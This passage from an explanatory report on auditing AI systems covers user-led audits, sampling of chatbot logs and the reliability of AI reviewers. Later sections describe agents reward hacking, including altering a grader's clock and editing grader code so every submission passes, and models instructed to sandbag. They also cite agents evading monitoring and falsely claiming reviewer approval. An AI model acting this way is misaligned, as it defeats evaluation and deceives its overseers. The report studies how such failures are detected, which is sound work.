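The predictions are probably least accurate for people whose views are rare among the annotators, since the model has few similar people to learn from. This is a serious limitation because the tool is meant to gather the views of people whose experience the experts lack.

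The method also needs a suitable dataset. Michelle Lam told Stanford HAI that an outside organisation could host an audit without the developer's cooperation, but would first have to obtain the data and then rely on public pressure for any change. Lam, Pan and colleagues announced a public version of IndieLabel, hosted by an outside organisation, in *Anyone Can Audit! Users Can Lead Their Own Algorithmic Audits with IndieLabel*. This version sends reports to the AI Vulnerability Database, which cannot make a developer act on them.

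Lam thinks the same approach could audit a social media feed or a system that rates job applicants. A chatbot would be harder to audit this way because it writes a new answer each time, and no annotators have already rated that answer.

### Using other people instead of predictions

WeAudit (2025), a tool for auditing models that generate images from text, lets other auditors add to one person's judgement. It divides an audit into six activities. The auditor explores by trying different prompts, inspects the images, reflects on whether they could harm anyone, and reports the problem. Auditors also discuss findings with one another and verify them. The activities are meant to be repeated, so an auditor might try more prompts after a discussion.

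This avoids IndieLabel's main weakness, because every opinion in the evidence comes from someone who looked at the output. But it takes much more human effort, and people who see one another's examples may start looking for the same things.

WeAudit's developers tested it in a field study lasting several weeks. Park and colleagues report that its users found subtle failures that others had overlooked. Industry practitioners thought the reports were specific enough to act on and were interested in adding them to their regular evaluations. This is encouraging, but interest is much weaker evidence than a fix. Four researchers on Park's team also helped build WeAudit, so the team's account is not independent.

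### What happens when AI agents help

Park and colleagues' Human-Agent Audit Collaboration system uses a process adapted from WeAudit and adds agents that suggest, review and draft. The human auditor can change or reject everything the agents produce.

The researchers evaluated the system by having 71 students from one university course test a shopping assistant. Most of the students had never done this kind of testing. Each spent 12 minutes looking for failures without AI help and 12 minutes with it. About half had the help first, so practice is unlikely to explain the difference. An "attack" here is an input intended to make the assistant fail, and the students themselves judged whether each one succeeded.

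| Measure | Without AI help | With AI help |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks tried | 248 | 310 |
| Mean success rate per student | 4.0% | 14.2% |
| Successful attacks in total | 11 (4.4%) | 51 (16.5%) |
| Mean number of attack strategies per student | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| Attacks whose result the student rated high or critical in severity | 14% | 43% |
| Median length of report | 16 words | 52 words |

Of the 71 students, 30 had a higher success rate with AI help, 6 had a lower one, and 35 had no successful attacks in either session.

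It is also unclear how much of the increase came from better attacks. In the assisted sessions, some students ignored the suggestions and wrote their own inputs, which succeeded 12.9% of the time, compared with 4.4% for inputs students wrote in the unassisted sessions. Park and colleagues suggest that students may have learned from the suggestions. But the AI reviewer also gave its opinion in the assisted sessions and flagged a failure after 275 of the 310 attacks, so students may simply have become more willing to call something a failure. To separate the two explanations, experts would have to judge the conversations without knowing which session they came from, as the researchers recommend for future work.

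The students counted only 51 attacks as successful, fewer than the reviewer flagged, but they kept most of its labels. In the flagged cases, their category of failure matched the reviewer's 96% of the time, and their severity rating matched 81% of the time. They submitted 150 of 160 AI-drafted reports without changing a word. One student admitted to not spending "much time actually thinking about it" when working with the AI. A 12-minute classroom exercise probably encourages this, and professional auditors with more time might edit more. Still, a person's signature on such a report is poor evidence that they checked it.

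The agent that suggested inputs had a more mixed effect. Twenty-four students said it helped them consider attacks they might not have thought of, but six said it narrowed their own ideas. Individual students tried a wider range of strategies with AI help, but the group as a whole did not, because together the students had already tried every strategy and found every type of failure at least once without it. An organisation with three auditors might therefore gain a lot from the suggestions, while one with 71 might gain little coverage and lose some of the variety that comes from people following their own experience.

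### Whose values should the audit apply?

Users who lead an audit bring their own ideas of what counts as a failure. The main argument for letting them do so is that people experience the same output differently, and a single standard can hide the difference. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, Kumar, Kelley and colleagues surveyed 17,280 people about comments from Reddit, Twitter and 4chan. People who had experienced harassment were more likely to call a random comment toxic, as were people from groups historically at risk of it, such as LGBTQ+ people and young adults. A classifier that reflects the average opinion will therefore let through more of what these people find harmful, although they are among those moderation is most meant to protect.

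One objection to these audits is that affected people disagree with one another. Participants in the IndieLabel study were divided over a slur for people with intellectual disabilities. Some objected only when a commenter used it as an insult, while others thought it had no place in their community. No classifier can satisfy both groups, so Lam argues that developers should know about such disagreements and then choose deliberately. This seems right, but it means that the audit only informs the developers' decision.

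*Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (Deng, Guo and colleagues, 2022) reports practitioners' warning that a majority vote can mask the bias an audit is looking for. Suppose 100 people judge an output, and 10 of them belong to the group it describes. Eight of those 10 find it harmful, as do five of the other 90. A majority vote would pass the output because only 13% of the panel objects, even though 80% of the people it describes find it harmful. Reporting the results separately for each group avoids this problem, though 10 people are too few for a precise estimate.

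Another objection is that ordinary people may be poor judges of systems they do not understand. Jackson, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond Bias Detection* with 110 paid participants recruited through the website Prolific. Each participant read descriptions of up to three of 13 government decision systems, such as one that ranks applicants for public housing. They rated how risky a mistake would be and chose from a list the groups it might harm. The researchers then compared these answers with their own.

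In 81.5% of responses, participants named at least one group that the researchers expected, but on average they named only about half of the expected groups for each system. They were good at recognising risks related to race and national origin, but when age was relevant they identified it only 43% of the time, and parental status only 29%. An auditing tool could help by prompting people to consider each group in turn.

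The risk ratings are less impressive. Participants rated systems as riskier when the researchers considered them more dangerous, and the relationship was statistically clear. But each extra point on the researchers' five-point severity scale raised the participants' rating by only 0.14 points, so the ratings of the least and most severe systems would differ by a little over half a point.

Jackson and colleagues conclude that the participants applied consistent principles while adapting to each case, but some answers don't fit this conclusion well. In general questions about fairness, 90% agreed that AI should consider people's needs and well-being, but 49.5% agreed that algorithms should focus only on their main goals and ignore people's needs and well-being. Roughly two in five participants must have agreed with both. The researchers suggest that the phrase "main goals" may have been unclear,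 which is plausible. An auditor who relies on stated values should check that people understand the questions.

Jackson and colleagues also found no significant link between risk ratings and gender, age, income, education or minority status. They take this as a reason to focus on helping people deliberate together and to worry less about demographic balance. But a sample of 110 people is too small to support that conclusion, especially since some minority groups had only a handful of members. Kumar and colleagues had more than 150 times as many participants and did find differences between groups. Their participants also reacted to actual comments, whereas Jackson's judged descriptions of systems that might never affect them. Jackson and colleagues themselves describe their participants as proxies for the people affected. Demographic balance still seems worth seeking, at least until someone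 repeats the study with those people.

Users' values should also carry more weight for some faults than for others. In the running example, the person who asked for 200 words is the best judge of whether a 600-word answer is acceptable. But whether someone is entitled to a public benefit depends on the law, so an answer about it can be wrong even if every user likes it.

### Recruiting auditors and getting something fixed

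Companies that want users to audit their products can struggle to recruit suitable people. Deng and colleagues interviewed 12 practitioners from nine technology companies, all of whom had tried involving users in auditing through individual sessions, group workshops or large-scale feedback. The practitioners had trouble finding people with the relevant identities and experience and giving them a good reason to take part. Privacy also makes recruitment harder, because a company that wants auditors with a particular disability or sexual orientation has to ask people about it.

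Eticas Foundation, which works on algorithm audits, has a more basic objection. It argues that these methods create barriers for vulnerable communities and shift the burden of auditing onto individual users, who may lack the technical knowledge to investigate a problem and build a case. IndieLabel removes much of the technical burden, but users still have to give their time and read unpleasant material. Companies should at least pay them, although a payment for each report, like the $5 in the Google Images diary study, may encourage weak reports.

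After recruiting users, practitioners have to decide how much to guide them. Users may not know where to start without guidance, but too much may lead them to repeat the team's assumptions and miss what the team missed. The students who began to imitate the AI's suggestions had a similar problem.

Some faults, though, do need firm guidance, such as the regional gap in wrong benefits answers from the running example. An organiser could have volunteers ask the assistant questions from both regions and check the answers against the official rules. If the error rates were 5% and 10%, about 435 questions for each region would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference, using the usual 5% threshold for a false alarm. Thirty-five volunteers could cover this by asking 25 questions each. Detecting the same difference from voluntary complaints would take nearly two years.

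Park and colleagues showed the students' findings to four practitioners who evaluate AI systems in online retail. The practitioners wanted to know what the auditors had tested as well as what had failed. This matters because five failures in 10 attempts and five in 500 call for different responses. The practitioners also disagreed about which findings to look at first. One started with the most common failures, another started with the most severe, and a third would escalate any privacy or fairness problem, however rare.

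Practitioners also wanted to repeat a successful attack after attempting a fix, to see whether it still worked. To make this possible, the report has to include the full conversation and the version of the system that produced it. One repeat is rarely enough, because an input that causes a failure 20% of the time will produce a sound answer 80% of the time even if nobody has fixed anything. The team would need 14 sound answers in a row to bring the chance of missing an unfixed failure below 5%.

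The practitioners also asked for checks on the auditing agents. They wanted to know when the suggested attacks had last been updated, and worried that the suggestions would become too similar. Replacing the AI reviewer between two audits may also reduce the number of failures found, even if the product has not improved. Park and colleagues therefore recommend recording the versions of both the auditing agents and the system under audit.

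A company may not act on a report even if it is clear and repeatable. Deng and colleagues interviewed practitioners who described fears of bad publicity, legal and privacy concerns, and profit motives that work against protecting marginalised groups. Some had turned to users partly because of these obstacles, since evidence from users helped them argue for fairness work inside their companies.

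## Reviewing logged interactions

Users' reports cover only the conversations that somebody chose to report. A company that stores its system's conversations can decide for itself which ones to examine, including those of people who never complained. A review of such records usually has seven steps:

1. Decide which records are eligible.
2. Remove details that identify people.
3. Draw a sample.
4. Label each record, for example by whether it contains a failure.
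5. Group the failures into types.
6. Estimate how common each type is.
7. Repeat the review over time.

### Choosing records and protecting the people in them

Which conversations a log review includes depends partly on users' permission and partly on the research question. Sheahan used only ChatGPT conversations from users whose settings let OpenAI improve its models with their data. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) reviewed 1.5 million conversations from the consumer version of Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, to study whether it undermines people's own judgement. They left out users who showed malicious intent, since a chatbot should not help those users pursue their goals. This is reasonable, but it means their figures do not cover misuse.

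An audit may also be limited to sensible uses of a system. Vadlamani and colleagues point out that somebody then has to define "within reason", and that a large audit needs automatic filters to apply the definition. Each filter makes some mistakes.

Conversations with a chatbot can contain names, diagnoses and family quarrels, so companies try to learn from them without having staff read them. *Clio* (2024) presents Anthropic's system for doing this and compares its output to Google Trends, which shows aggregate data on what people search for. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of how to extract private information from that output, describes the safeguards. A language model writes a short description of each conversation, such as what the user asked for, with instructions to omit personal details. The system groups similar descriptions and discards groups with few conversations (fewer than 50,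 for example) or few users. Another model then grades the summary of each remaining group from 1 to 5 for privacy.

These safeguards make rare failures harder to find. In the running example, the assistant destroys a user's data in 10 conversations a month. Even if the review covered every conversation, collecting a group of 50 would take five months. A separate count of labelled failures could still include the 10 cases, but no auditor would see a summary of what went wrong.

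Privacy also limits how labels can be checked. In an earlier study, Anthropic compared Claude's labels with people's only on conversations that users had chosen to share, for instance by submitting feedback or reporting a bug. Those conversations may be unusual, so good agreement on them may not carry over to the rest.

Outside researchers usually have no access to these records. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, designed their own studies of about 250,000 conversations each. The groups chose the questions and did the analysis, but they depended on Anthropic to collect the data.

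### Random samples give rates

In a simple random sample, every eligible record has the same chance of selection, so the share of failures in the sample estimates the share in all eligible traffic. Suppose reviewers read 10,000 of the 1,000,000 conversations that the assistant in the running example handles each month. They should find about 200 ignored length limits, which would put the true rate between roughly 1.7% and 2.3%. Precision depends almost entirely on sample size, so a company with 100 times the traffic would need to read about the same number of conversations to be as precise.

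The same sample would have just under a 10% chance of including even one case of deleted data. It would contain only about 200 benefits questions from each region, with around 10 wrong answers for one and 20 for the other, so a test at the usual 5% threshold would detect the regional gap only about half the time.

Auditors can read fewer conversations by using stratified sampling, which means dividing the traffic into groups and drawing a random sample from each. As calculated for volunteers, 435 questions per region would give an 80% chance of detecting the gap. Reviewers would need to read 870 conversations if they first sorted the traffic by topic and region, but about 21,750 to find as many benefits questions in a random sample of all traffic.

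### Targeted samples find more failures

Stratified sampling works when the auditor knows which topic or group to look at. Auditors can find rare failures elsewhere by using a program to flag suspicious conversations. OpenAI's *A holistic approach to undesired content detection in the real world* (2024) describes an earlier use of this idea, an "active learning" pipeline that captured rare events for training a content filter.

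OpenAI's newer method, LASER (Logistic Augmented Sampling over Embeddings, Recursively), combines logistic classifiers with reasoning models to find the most valuable data for safety evaluations. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and texts with similar meanings have similar numbers. A logistic classifier can turn those numbers into a probability, such as the probability that a conversation contains a failure. The classifier is a simple program that takes almost no compute to run, whereas a reasoning model works through each conversation at length.

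A recursive sampler of this general kind works in rounds:

1. A reasoning model labels a small starting batch of conversations.
2. The classifier learns from those labels and scores all the other conversations.
3. The reasoning model labels a new batch, drawn mostly from the conversations with high scores.
4. The classifier learns from the larger set of labels, and the process repeats.

The expensive model therefore reads only a small part of the traffic. Because the classifier is trained on failures the auditors have already found, it may keep finding similar ones and give low scores to new kinds. Including some randomly chosen conversations in every batch reduces this risk.

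Targeting also distorts the estimated failure rate, because it over-represents suspicious conversations in the sample. Auditors can correct for this by weighting each failure by the number of conversations it represents. If reviewers read half of a group, each failure they find there counts as two. The example below uses invented figures to show this correction for the deleted data.

| | Conversations | True cases | Number read | Cases expected in those read | Weight of each case |
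|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the classifier | 5,000 | 8 | 2,500 | 4 | 2 |
| Not flagged | 995,000 | 2 | 5,000 | 0.01 | 199 |

Reviewers read 7,500 conversations and find about four cases, whereas a random sample of the same size would contain an average of 0.075. Reporting the raw share, four in 7,500, would give a rate more than 50 times the true one. Reweighting the four cases gives an estimate of eight a month, close to the true figure of 10.

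The estimate is uncertain. About one month in 100, the reviewers will find a case among the unflagged conversations, and the estimate will jump by 199. In the other months they will find none there, but finding no failures in 5,000 conversations is compatible with a rate of up to about 0.06%, or nearly 600 cases in the unflagged traffic. The audit can show that the fault is real and supply examples for engineers to study, but it cannot show that the fault is as rare as 10 in a million.

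Some published reviews describe individual cases without estimating how common they are. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) presents operations, from scams to cyberattacks, that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases and notes that they are not typical, so readers can learn from them how people misuse Claude but not how often.

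### Looking for users who become upset

Sheahan's search of ChatGPT logs started from conversations in which the user's mood had worsened. When the AI reviewers attributed the change to ChatGPT, they quoted evidence. They had no list of failures to look for, so they could in principle find types of failure that OpenAI had no test for.

These conversations were roughly twice as likely as others to contain violations of the Model Spec. Mood is therefore a useful but weak signal. Suppose mood worsens in 5% of conversations, and 2% of those contain a violation, compared with 1% of the rest. Out of 10,000 conversations, the 500 with a worsening mood would contain 10 violations and the other 9,500 would contain 95. Reviewers who read only the 500 would miss about 90% of the violations. Conversation length may also explain part of the link, since a longer conversation gives the user more time to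 become upset and the assistant more chances to break a rule. Sheahan does not report a comparison of conversations of similar length.

The individual cases are more persuasive than the ratio. In one, a user asked for an Excel macro, a small program that runs inside a spreadsheet, to delete selected data under certain conditions. The request didn't make clear whether to remove entire rows or only the cells in particular columns. ChatGPT assumed entire rows without asking, and didn't provide a backup. The user ran the macro and then reported that it had deleted all of their data.

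A reviewer who saw only the request and the code could have called the code risky, but could not have known it was wrong, because the user might have wanted whole rows removed. The user's later reply showed that it was wrong. If the user had given up without replying, the log would have looked like a completed task.

In another case, a user wanted to make a girl they were interested in cry, and ChatGPT suggested escalating tactics. The reviewers noticed the conversation because the user grew anxious about whether she would reply. But ChatGPT broke a rule against negativity toward individuals, which here mainly protects the girl, who took no part in the conversation. If the tactics had worked and delighted the user, a search for worsening moods would probably have missed the harm to her.

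Luck also played a part in another case, which Sheahan calls "a fortunate catch". A user asked for help polishing a message that begged someone for a gift card, a common pattern in romance scams. The AI reviewers took the distress described in the message as a sign of the user's own mood.

Other cases were less serious but would be hard to anticipate in a test. ChatGPT promised to keep working in the background, which it could not do, and left a user waiting for hours. In another conversation, it ended eight messages in a row with the same offer to help further instead of taking the obvious next step. Each of those messages looks harmless alone, so a reviewer has to read the whole conversation to see the fault.

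To check the method, Sheahan compared the problems that reviewers found in three models. The reviewers found GPT-5 less colloquial than GPT-4o but less prone to untrue statements, and GPT-5.1 better than GPT-5 at following instructions. These differences matched public comments and OpenAI's release notes. This is good evidence that the reviewers detect real differences, but the comparison cannot show what share of the unknown failures they find.

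### Harmful patterns in Claude conversations

Searching for unhappy users works poorly for finding failures that people enjoy. Sharma and colleagues looked for one such failure, which they call disempowerment. They consider a conversation disempowering if it leads the user to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that are not really their own, or act against their values. Logs rarely show what someone truly values, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for disempowerment.

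The conversations took place from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, removed irrelevant ones, such as purely technical work. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for each type of potential harm. For example, it rated the potential for distorted beliefs as severe if Claude confirmed a user's delusion or supplied fabricated information. It also looked for signs that harm had occurred, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message that Claude had written.

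| Type | Severe potential | Signs of actual harm |
|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | 0.076% (about 1 in 1,300) | 0.048% |
| Distorted value judgements | Between 0.01% and 0.1% | None found |
| Distorted actions | Between 0.01% and 0.1% | 0.018% |

These rates are low, but Sharma and colleagues calculate that 0.076% of 100 million daily conversations would be 76,000. The initial screening kept almost 90% of the relevant conversations, so the true rates are probably somewhat higher. Opus's ratings were within one level of a person's more than 95% of the time, which is a lenient test on a four-level scale. The researchers warn against treating the figures as precise.

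The rate also varied widely by topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one type of harm, as did about 5% of those about health. In software development, which made up about 40% of all conversations, the figure was below 1%.

The grouped summaries describe what happened in the conversations behind the numbers. In one group, Claude treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof that the user was under surveillance, using words such as "CONFIRMED". In another, users sent messages that Claude had drafted to partners or relatives and then regretted it. A common complaint was "it wasn't me". Most users who had adopted false beliefs expressed no regret.

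In a separate set of more than 500,000 rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for harm received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. Ratings were below average only where users showed signs of having acted against their values or adopted judgements not their own, and those signs often included regret. An operator who investigated only conversations with bad ratings or unhappy users would therefore miss many of those that concerned Sharma and colleagues.

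Anthropic has since used similar methods to study a narrower topic, conversations in which people seek personal guidance. Its *Societal Impacts* page reports that these made up about 6% of a random sample of one million conversations, and that the company compared rates of excessive praise or agreement across subjects. According to ThePrint, the study also drew on 100,000 conversations with user feedback, and Anthropic said it used the findings to improve the training of Claude Opus 4.7.

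### Logs do not supply the standard

OpenAI's reviewers applied the company's Model Spec, and Sharma and colleagues wrote a severity scale. Neither standard came from the logs. The dispute over COMPAS shows how much the choice of standard matters. ProPublica used the false-positive rate, which is the share of people who did not reoffend whom the tool had rated high-risk. Northpointe used the false discovery rate, which is the share of people rated high-risk who did not reoffend.

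In the earlier example with two groups of 100, the false discovery rate was 20% in both, but the false-positive rate was 20% in group A and 5% in group B. Adjusting the tool to satisfy one side can make it fail the other side's test. Suppose the developer raises group B's false-positive rate to 20% so that the tool passes ProPublica's test. The tool still rates 16 of the 20 people in group B who reoffend as high-risk, but it must now also give that rating to 16 of the 80 who do not. Half of the 32 people rated high-risk in group B then do not reoffend, so the false discovery rate is 50% in group B but 20% in group A, and the tool fails Northpointe's test.

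The conflict follows from a simple identity. If *p* is the share of a group that reoffends, *d* is the false discovery rate and *s* is the share of reoffenders whom the tool rates high-risk, then:

**false-positive rate = s × p/(1 − p) × d/(1 − d)**

If two groups have the same *s* and *d* but different values of *p*, their false-positive rates must differ unless the tool makes no false accusations. A larger log would estimate each quantity more precisely but would not resolve the conflict. Vadlamani and colleagues describe an auditing program, AVOIR, that confirmed each side's claim when its users entered that side's definition.

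Laws and regulations sometimes determine which standard reviewers apply. Under the four-fifths rule in US employment guidelines, it is a warning sign if one group's selection rate is less than 80% of the rate for the group with the highest rate. Safety has fewer agreed definitions. Vadlamani and colleagues complain that much of the research on it assumes "we know unsafe behavior when we see it", which leaves reviewers with few criteria they can apply consistently.

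### What logs leave out

A transcript often doesn't show why the user wanted something. The student in the MonitrLLM pilot who rated a flawed conversation 4 out of 5 had to explain the problem in a note. Whether the system failed at all can also depend on the user's purpose. Sheahan could not be certain whether ChatGPT had broken the Model Spec in the gift-card case, because that depended on whether the user had expressed an intention to deceive.

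Most consequences happen after the conversation ends. Sharma and colleagues could detect regret only if the user returned to the same conversation and expressed it, so they regard their rates of actual harm as lower bounds. They also examined each conversation separately, so they could not see someone becoming more dependent over several months. Logs from systems that make decisions have a related gap. An employer can observe how the people it hired perform, but a hiring filter's log cannot show how well rejected applicants would have done.

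Excluded traffic may differ from the rest in ways the auditor cannot measure. People who refuse to share their data may discuss more sensitive subjects, and business customers use chatbots for different work. A random sample of the eligible conversations, however large, provides no information about either group.

Finally, people who stop using a system no longer appear in new logs, which can make its failure rate fall. Suppose 10,000 people each have one conversation a month with an assistant. It fails 30% of the time for 1,000 of them, who have difficult requests, and 2% of the time for the other 9,000, so the overall failure rate is 4.8%. If half of the 1,000 stop using the assistant, the rate falls to about 3.5% the next month, although the assistant has not improved. Auditors should therefore check how many users left and whether they had more failures than those who stayed.

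### Monitoring as a continuing test

A single review describes one period, but an operator usually wants to know whether failures have risen above an acceptable level. In Vadlamani and colleagues' statistical approach, the operator sets a limit on a type of failure and keeps testing whether the system exceeds it.

As with user reports, an ordinary test repeated every day would give false alarms: at a 5% risk per test, the chance of at least one in 30 days is nearly 80%. The sequential tests that detected the vaccine side effect avoid this problem, and the same approach suits a random sample of logs. Suppose the operator of the assistant in the running example accepts ignored length limits in up to 2% of conversations, and wants to know if the rate reaches 4%:

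1. Start a score at 1.
2. Review randomly chosen conversations one at a time. Multiply the score by 2 if the conversation contains the failure, and by about 0.98 if it does not.
3. Raise an alarm if the score reaches 20.

Each multiplier compares how likely the result would be at the two rates. A failure is twice as likely at 4% as at 2%, and a sound conversation is 96/98 times as likely. If the true rate stays at or below 2%, the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however long the monitoring continues. The alarm comes after about 400 conversations on average if the rate is 4% from the start, and after about 4,000 if it is 3%. An operator who worries about smaller increases could use multipliers designed for 3%, which would cut the 4,000 to about 1,400.

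During long periods of good performance, the score sinks towards zero and then takes a long time to climb back when something goes wrong. The operator can restart it at 1 every month, but each restart brings a new 5% risk of a false alarm. The test also assumes that somebody can label each conversation soon after it happens. This is easy when checking a word limit, but Vadlamani and colleagues note that the correct label may arrive late or never. For a tool like COMPAS, it can take years to learn who reoffended.

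An alarm shows that the rate has passed the limit, but not why. Sharma and colleagues faced this problem when they examined rated conversations from late 2024 to late 2025, which they had to use because Anthropic keeps ordinary ones for a limited period. The share with moderate or severe potential for harm rose, most sharply around June 2025, shortly after the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.

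One possible explanation was that people had started discussing riskier subjects. This can raise the overall rate even if the model's behavior hasn't changed. For example, if 8% of relationship conversations and 1% of all others are harmful, the overall rate rises from 1.35% to 1.7% when relationship conversations grow from 5% to 10% of traffic. Sharma and colleagues therefore checked the high-risk subjects separately and found that harmful potential had increased within them too.

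That still did not prove the new models were responsible. The increase was gradual, whereas a change caused only by a new model should appear soon after its release. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or different people may have started leaving ratings. People may also have submitted fewer complaints about simple errors as models improved, which would have made the harmful conversations a larger share of submissions.

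## How far an AI reviewer can be trusted

A person who spent two minutes on each of the 1.5 million Claude conversations in Anthropic's disempowerment study would need about 25 years of full-time work. Log reviews of that size are possible only because language models label the conversations, as they did in OpenAI's search for users who became upset. Simulated audits also need AI reviewers, because a model can write responses much faster than people can read them. In both methods, the reviewer's mistakes affect the results. If a reviewer flags 3% of conversations, an auditor who doesn't know its error rates can't tell whether the real figure is 3%, 1% or close to zero.

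### Checking a reviewer against human labels

The usual check has four steps:

1. People read a set of transcripts and label each one as containing the failure or not.
2. The AI reviewer scores the same transcripts, for instance from 0 to 10, without seeing the labels.
3. The auditor chooses a cut-off and treats every transcript that scores above it as flagged.
4. The auditor calculates the share of bad transcripts flagged (the sensitivity) and the share of sound ones flagged (the false-positive rate).

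A lower cut-off raises both figures, so a fair comparison between reviewers has to hold one figure fixed. METR (2025) fixed the false-positive rate at 5% because it estimated that its researchers could handle about that many false flags during an evaluation.

METR ran this check on MALT, a collection of 10,919 transcripts that it built for the purpose. They record AI agents (models that carry out a task in many steps, using tools) working mostly on software and research problems. METR focused on two kinds of failure:

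- **Reward hacking** is getting a good score by exploiting how a task is graded or by ignoring its rules.
- **Sandbagging** is deliberately performing worse than the model can.

METR found 103 real examples of reward hacking by looking for suspicious scores and searching for words such as "cheating". It found no natural examples of most types of sandbagging, so it instructed Claude 3.7 Sonnet to sabotage tasks and had another model remove any mention of the instruction. For example, the other model changed "Since I'm supposed to sabotage this task" to "I want to sabotage this task".

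Human labels can be wrong too. METR thinks 8,229 of the transcripts are sound, but nobody read them closely, and it estimates that about 6% of those labels are mistaken. A perfect reviewer would flag the mislabeled transcripts, so its false-positive rate would appear to be above METR's limit. METR therefore tested reviewers only on the 2,690 transcripts that people had checked.

At the 5% limit, the best reviewers caught 87% of reward hacking and 78% of sandbagging. In one surprising miss, an agent asked to make a program run faster altered the clock that the scoring program used. The reviewer, OpenAI's o4-mini, scored the transcript 0 and wrote that the agent had not tampered with any timers.

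### A re-test with newer models

Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, repeated the test with two of METR's original reviewers, GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano, and three newer models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. At a 5% false-positive rate, the strongest reviewers caught nearly all the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging. OpenTools' news summary, *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, reports that GPT-5 caught 98% of the reward hacking and gives a range of 71% to 81% for sandbagging.

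In one case that every reviewer caught, OpenAI's o3 had to build a system for solving a programming problem. It found that it shared some code with the grader and edited that code so that every submission would pass. It also explained the plan in its reasoning.

GPT-5 was METR's best reviewer in 2025, so if it now catches 98% of reward hacking, newer models can't be the whole reason for the improvement. The small number of examples may also account for some of the improvement, because with about 100 cases, a measured sensitivity of 87% is compatible with a true sensitivity of about 79% to 92%.

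The sandbagging result has a different weakness, which is that the models in those transcripts had been told to sabotage their work and often stated that intention in their reasoning. Reviewers still missed about one case in five. METR expects real sandbagging to be subtler, and warns that some of it may be impossible to detect from a transcript. Its test was also easier than ordinary auditing because reviewers only had to distinguish sandbagging from entirely sound work, not from transcripts that were odd in some other way.

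Hall and Thompson draw on this test and a second dataset of risky things agents did for users "in the wild". They conclude that AI reviewers are extremely useful for estimating how common bad behaviour is, but that the models they tested aren't good enough where an auditor must catch nearly every case. The arithmetic of rare failures supports the second conclusion and shows that the first holds only under a certain condition.

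### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose an auditor has 100,000 transcripts, 1% of which are bad, and an AI reviewer that catches 80% of the bad ones and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. Those rates are about the same as the best reviewers had for sandbagging.

- Of the 1,000 bad transcripts, the reviewer flags 800 and misses 200.
- Of the 99,000 sound transcripts, it flags 4,950.

That makes 5,750 flags, of which 800, or about 14%, are right. The reviewer is wrong about only one sound transcript in 20, but there are 99 sound transcripts for every bad one. The share of correct flags therefore depends heavily on how common the failure is:

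| Bad transcripts in 100,000 | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 (10%) | 8,000 | 4,500 | 64% |
| 2,000 (2%) | 1,600 | 4,900 | 25% |
| 1,000 (1%) | 800 | 4,950 | 14% |
| 100 (0.1%) | 80 | 4,995 | 1.6% |

Rates of 1% or 2% are realistic for serious failures. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, studied 8,600 real coding sessions for the research organisation Transluce. Severe cases of agents evading monitoring and of agents overstating their success each appeared in around 2% of sessions. Some agents falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved their work.

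The fault in the running example, deleted spreadsheet data, occurs in 10 of 1,000,000 conversations. This reviewer would catch eight of them but also raise 50,000 false flags, so picking out the real cases would be hopeless without some other clue.

Raising the cut-off would reduce false flags, but it would also lower sensitivity. With a false-positive rate of 0.5%, the 1% example would produce 495 false flags. METR found significant room for improvement where an auditor can accept very few false positives. Its reviewers also rarely used the middle of the scale. If most scores are 0 or 10, there are few useful places to put the cut-off.

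### Correcting the flagged rate

An auditor who only wants the prevalence doesn't need to know which flags are right. The flagged transcripts are a mixture of correct and false flags:

**flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + false-positive rate × (1 − true rate)**

Rearranging this gives the correction:

**true rate = (flagged rate − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)**

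In the example, the reviewer flags 5.75% of transcripts. Subtracting the 5% false-positive rate leaves 0.75%, and dividing that by 75% (80% minus 5%) gives the true rate, 1%. Epidemiologists use the same formula for imperfect medical tests.

But the auditor has to estimate the error rates from a limited number of human labels. MALT has 1,014 transcripts that people confirmed as sound. If a reviewer flags 5% of them, its real false-positive rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 6.5%. At 4%, the formula gives a prevalence of 2.3%. At 6.5%, it gives a negative number, which in practice means that the true rate could be zero. An auditor who reported only "1%" would hide that the data fit any rate from zero to 2.3%.

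The same uncertainty hardly matters for a common failure. If the true rate is 20%, the reviewer also flags 20%, and the two extremes give estimates of about 21% and 18%. Hall and Thompson's favourable view of AI reviewers for measuring prevalence is therefore right for failures that are common compared with the reviewer's false-positive rate. It doesn't hold for a failure that occurs in 1% of transcripts unless the auditor knows the error rates very precisely. Measuring a 5% false-positive rate to within a tenth of a percentage point would take about 180,000 sound transcripts with reliable labels.

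Uncertainty about sensitivity does less damage here. If it were 70% instead of 80%, the estimate would rise only from 1% to about 1.15%.

Error rates can also change when the reviewer moves to new material. A reviewer tested on software tasks may raise more false alarms on conversations about relationships, where sound answers look different. Auditors should therefore label some of the traffic they are auditing. In the example, reading 500 of the 5,750 flagged transcripts, chosen at random, would find about 70 real failures. This implies that roughly 600 to 1,000 of all the flagged transcripts are real failures, so the prevalence must be at least about 0.6%. Reading 500 unflagged transcripts would find only about one of the 200 missed cases, which is too few to estimate the total.

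Changes in the true rate over time are easier to measure than the rate itself. If the flagged rate rises from 5.75% to 6.5% and the error rates stay the same, the true rate has risen by about one percentage point, even if nobody knows the false-positive rate exactly. This works only if the operator keeps the same reviewer and users keep bringing similar tasks.

### An investigation that relied on AI analysts

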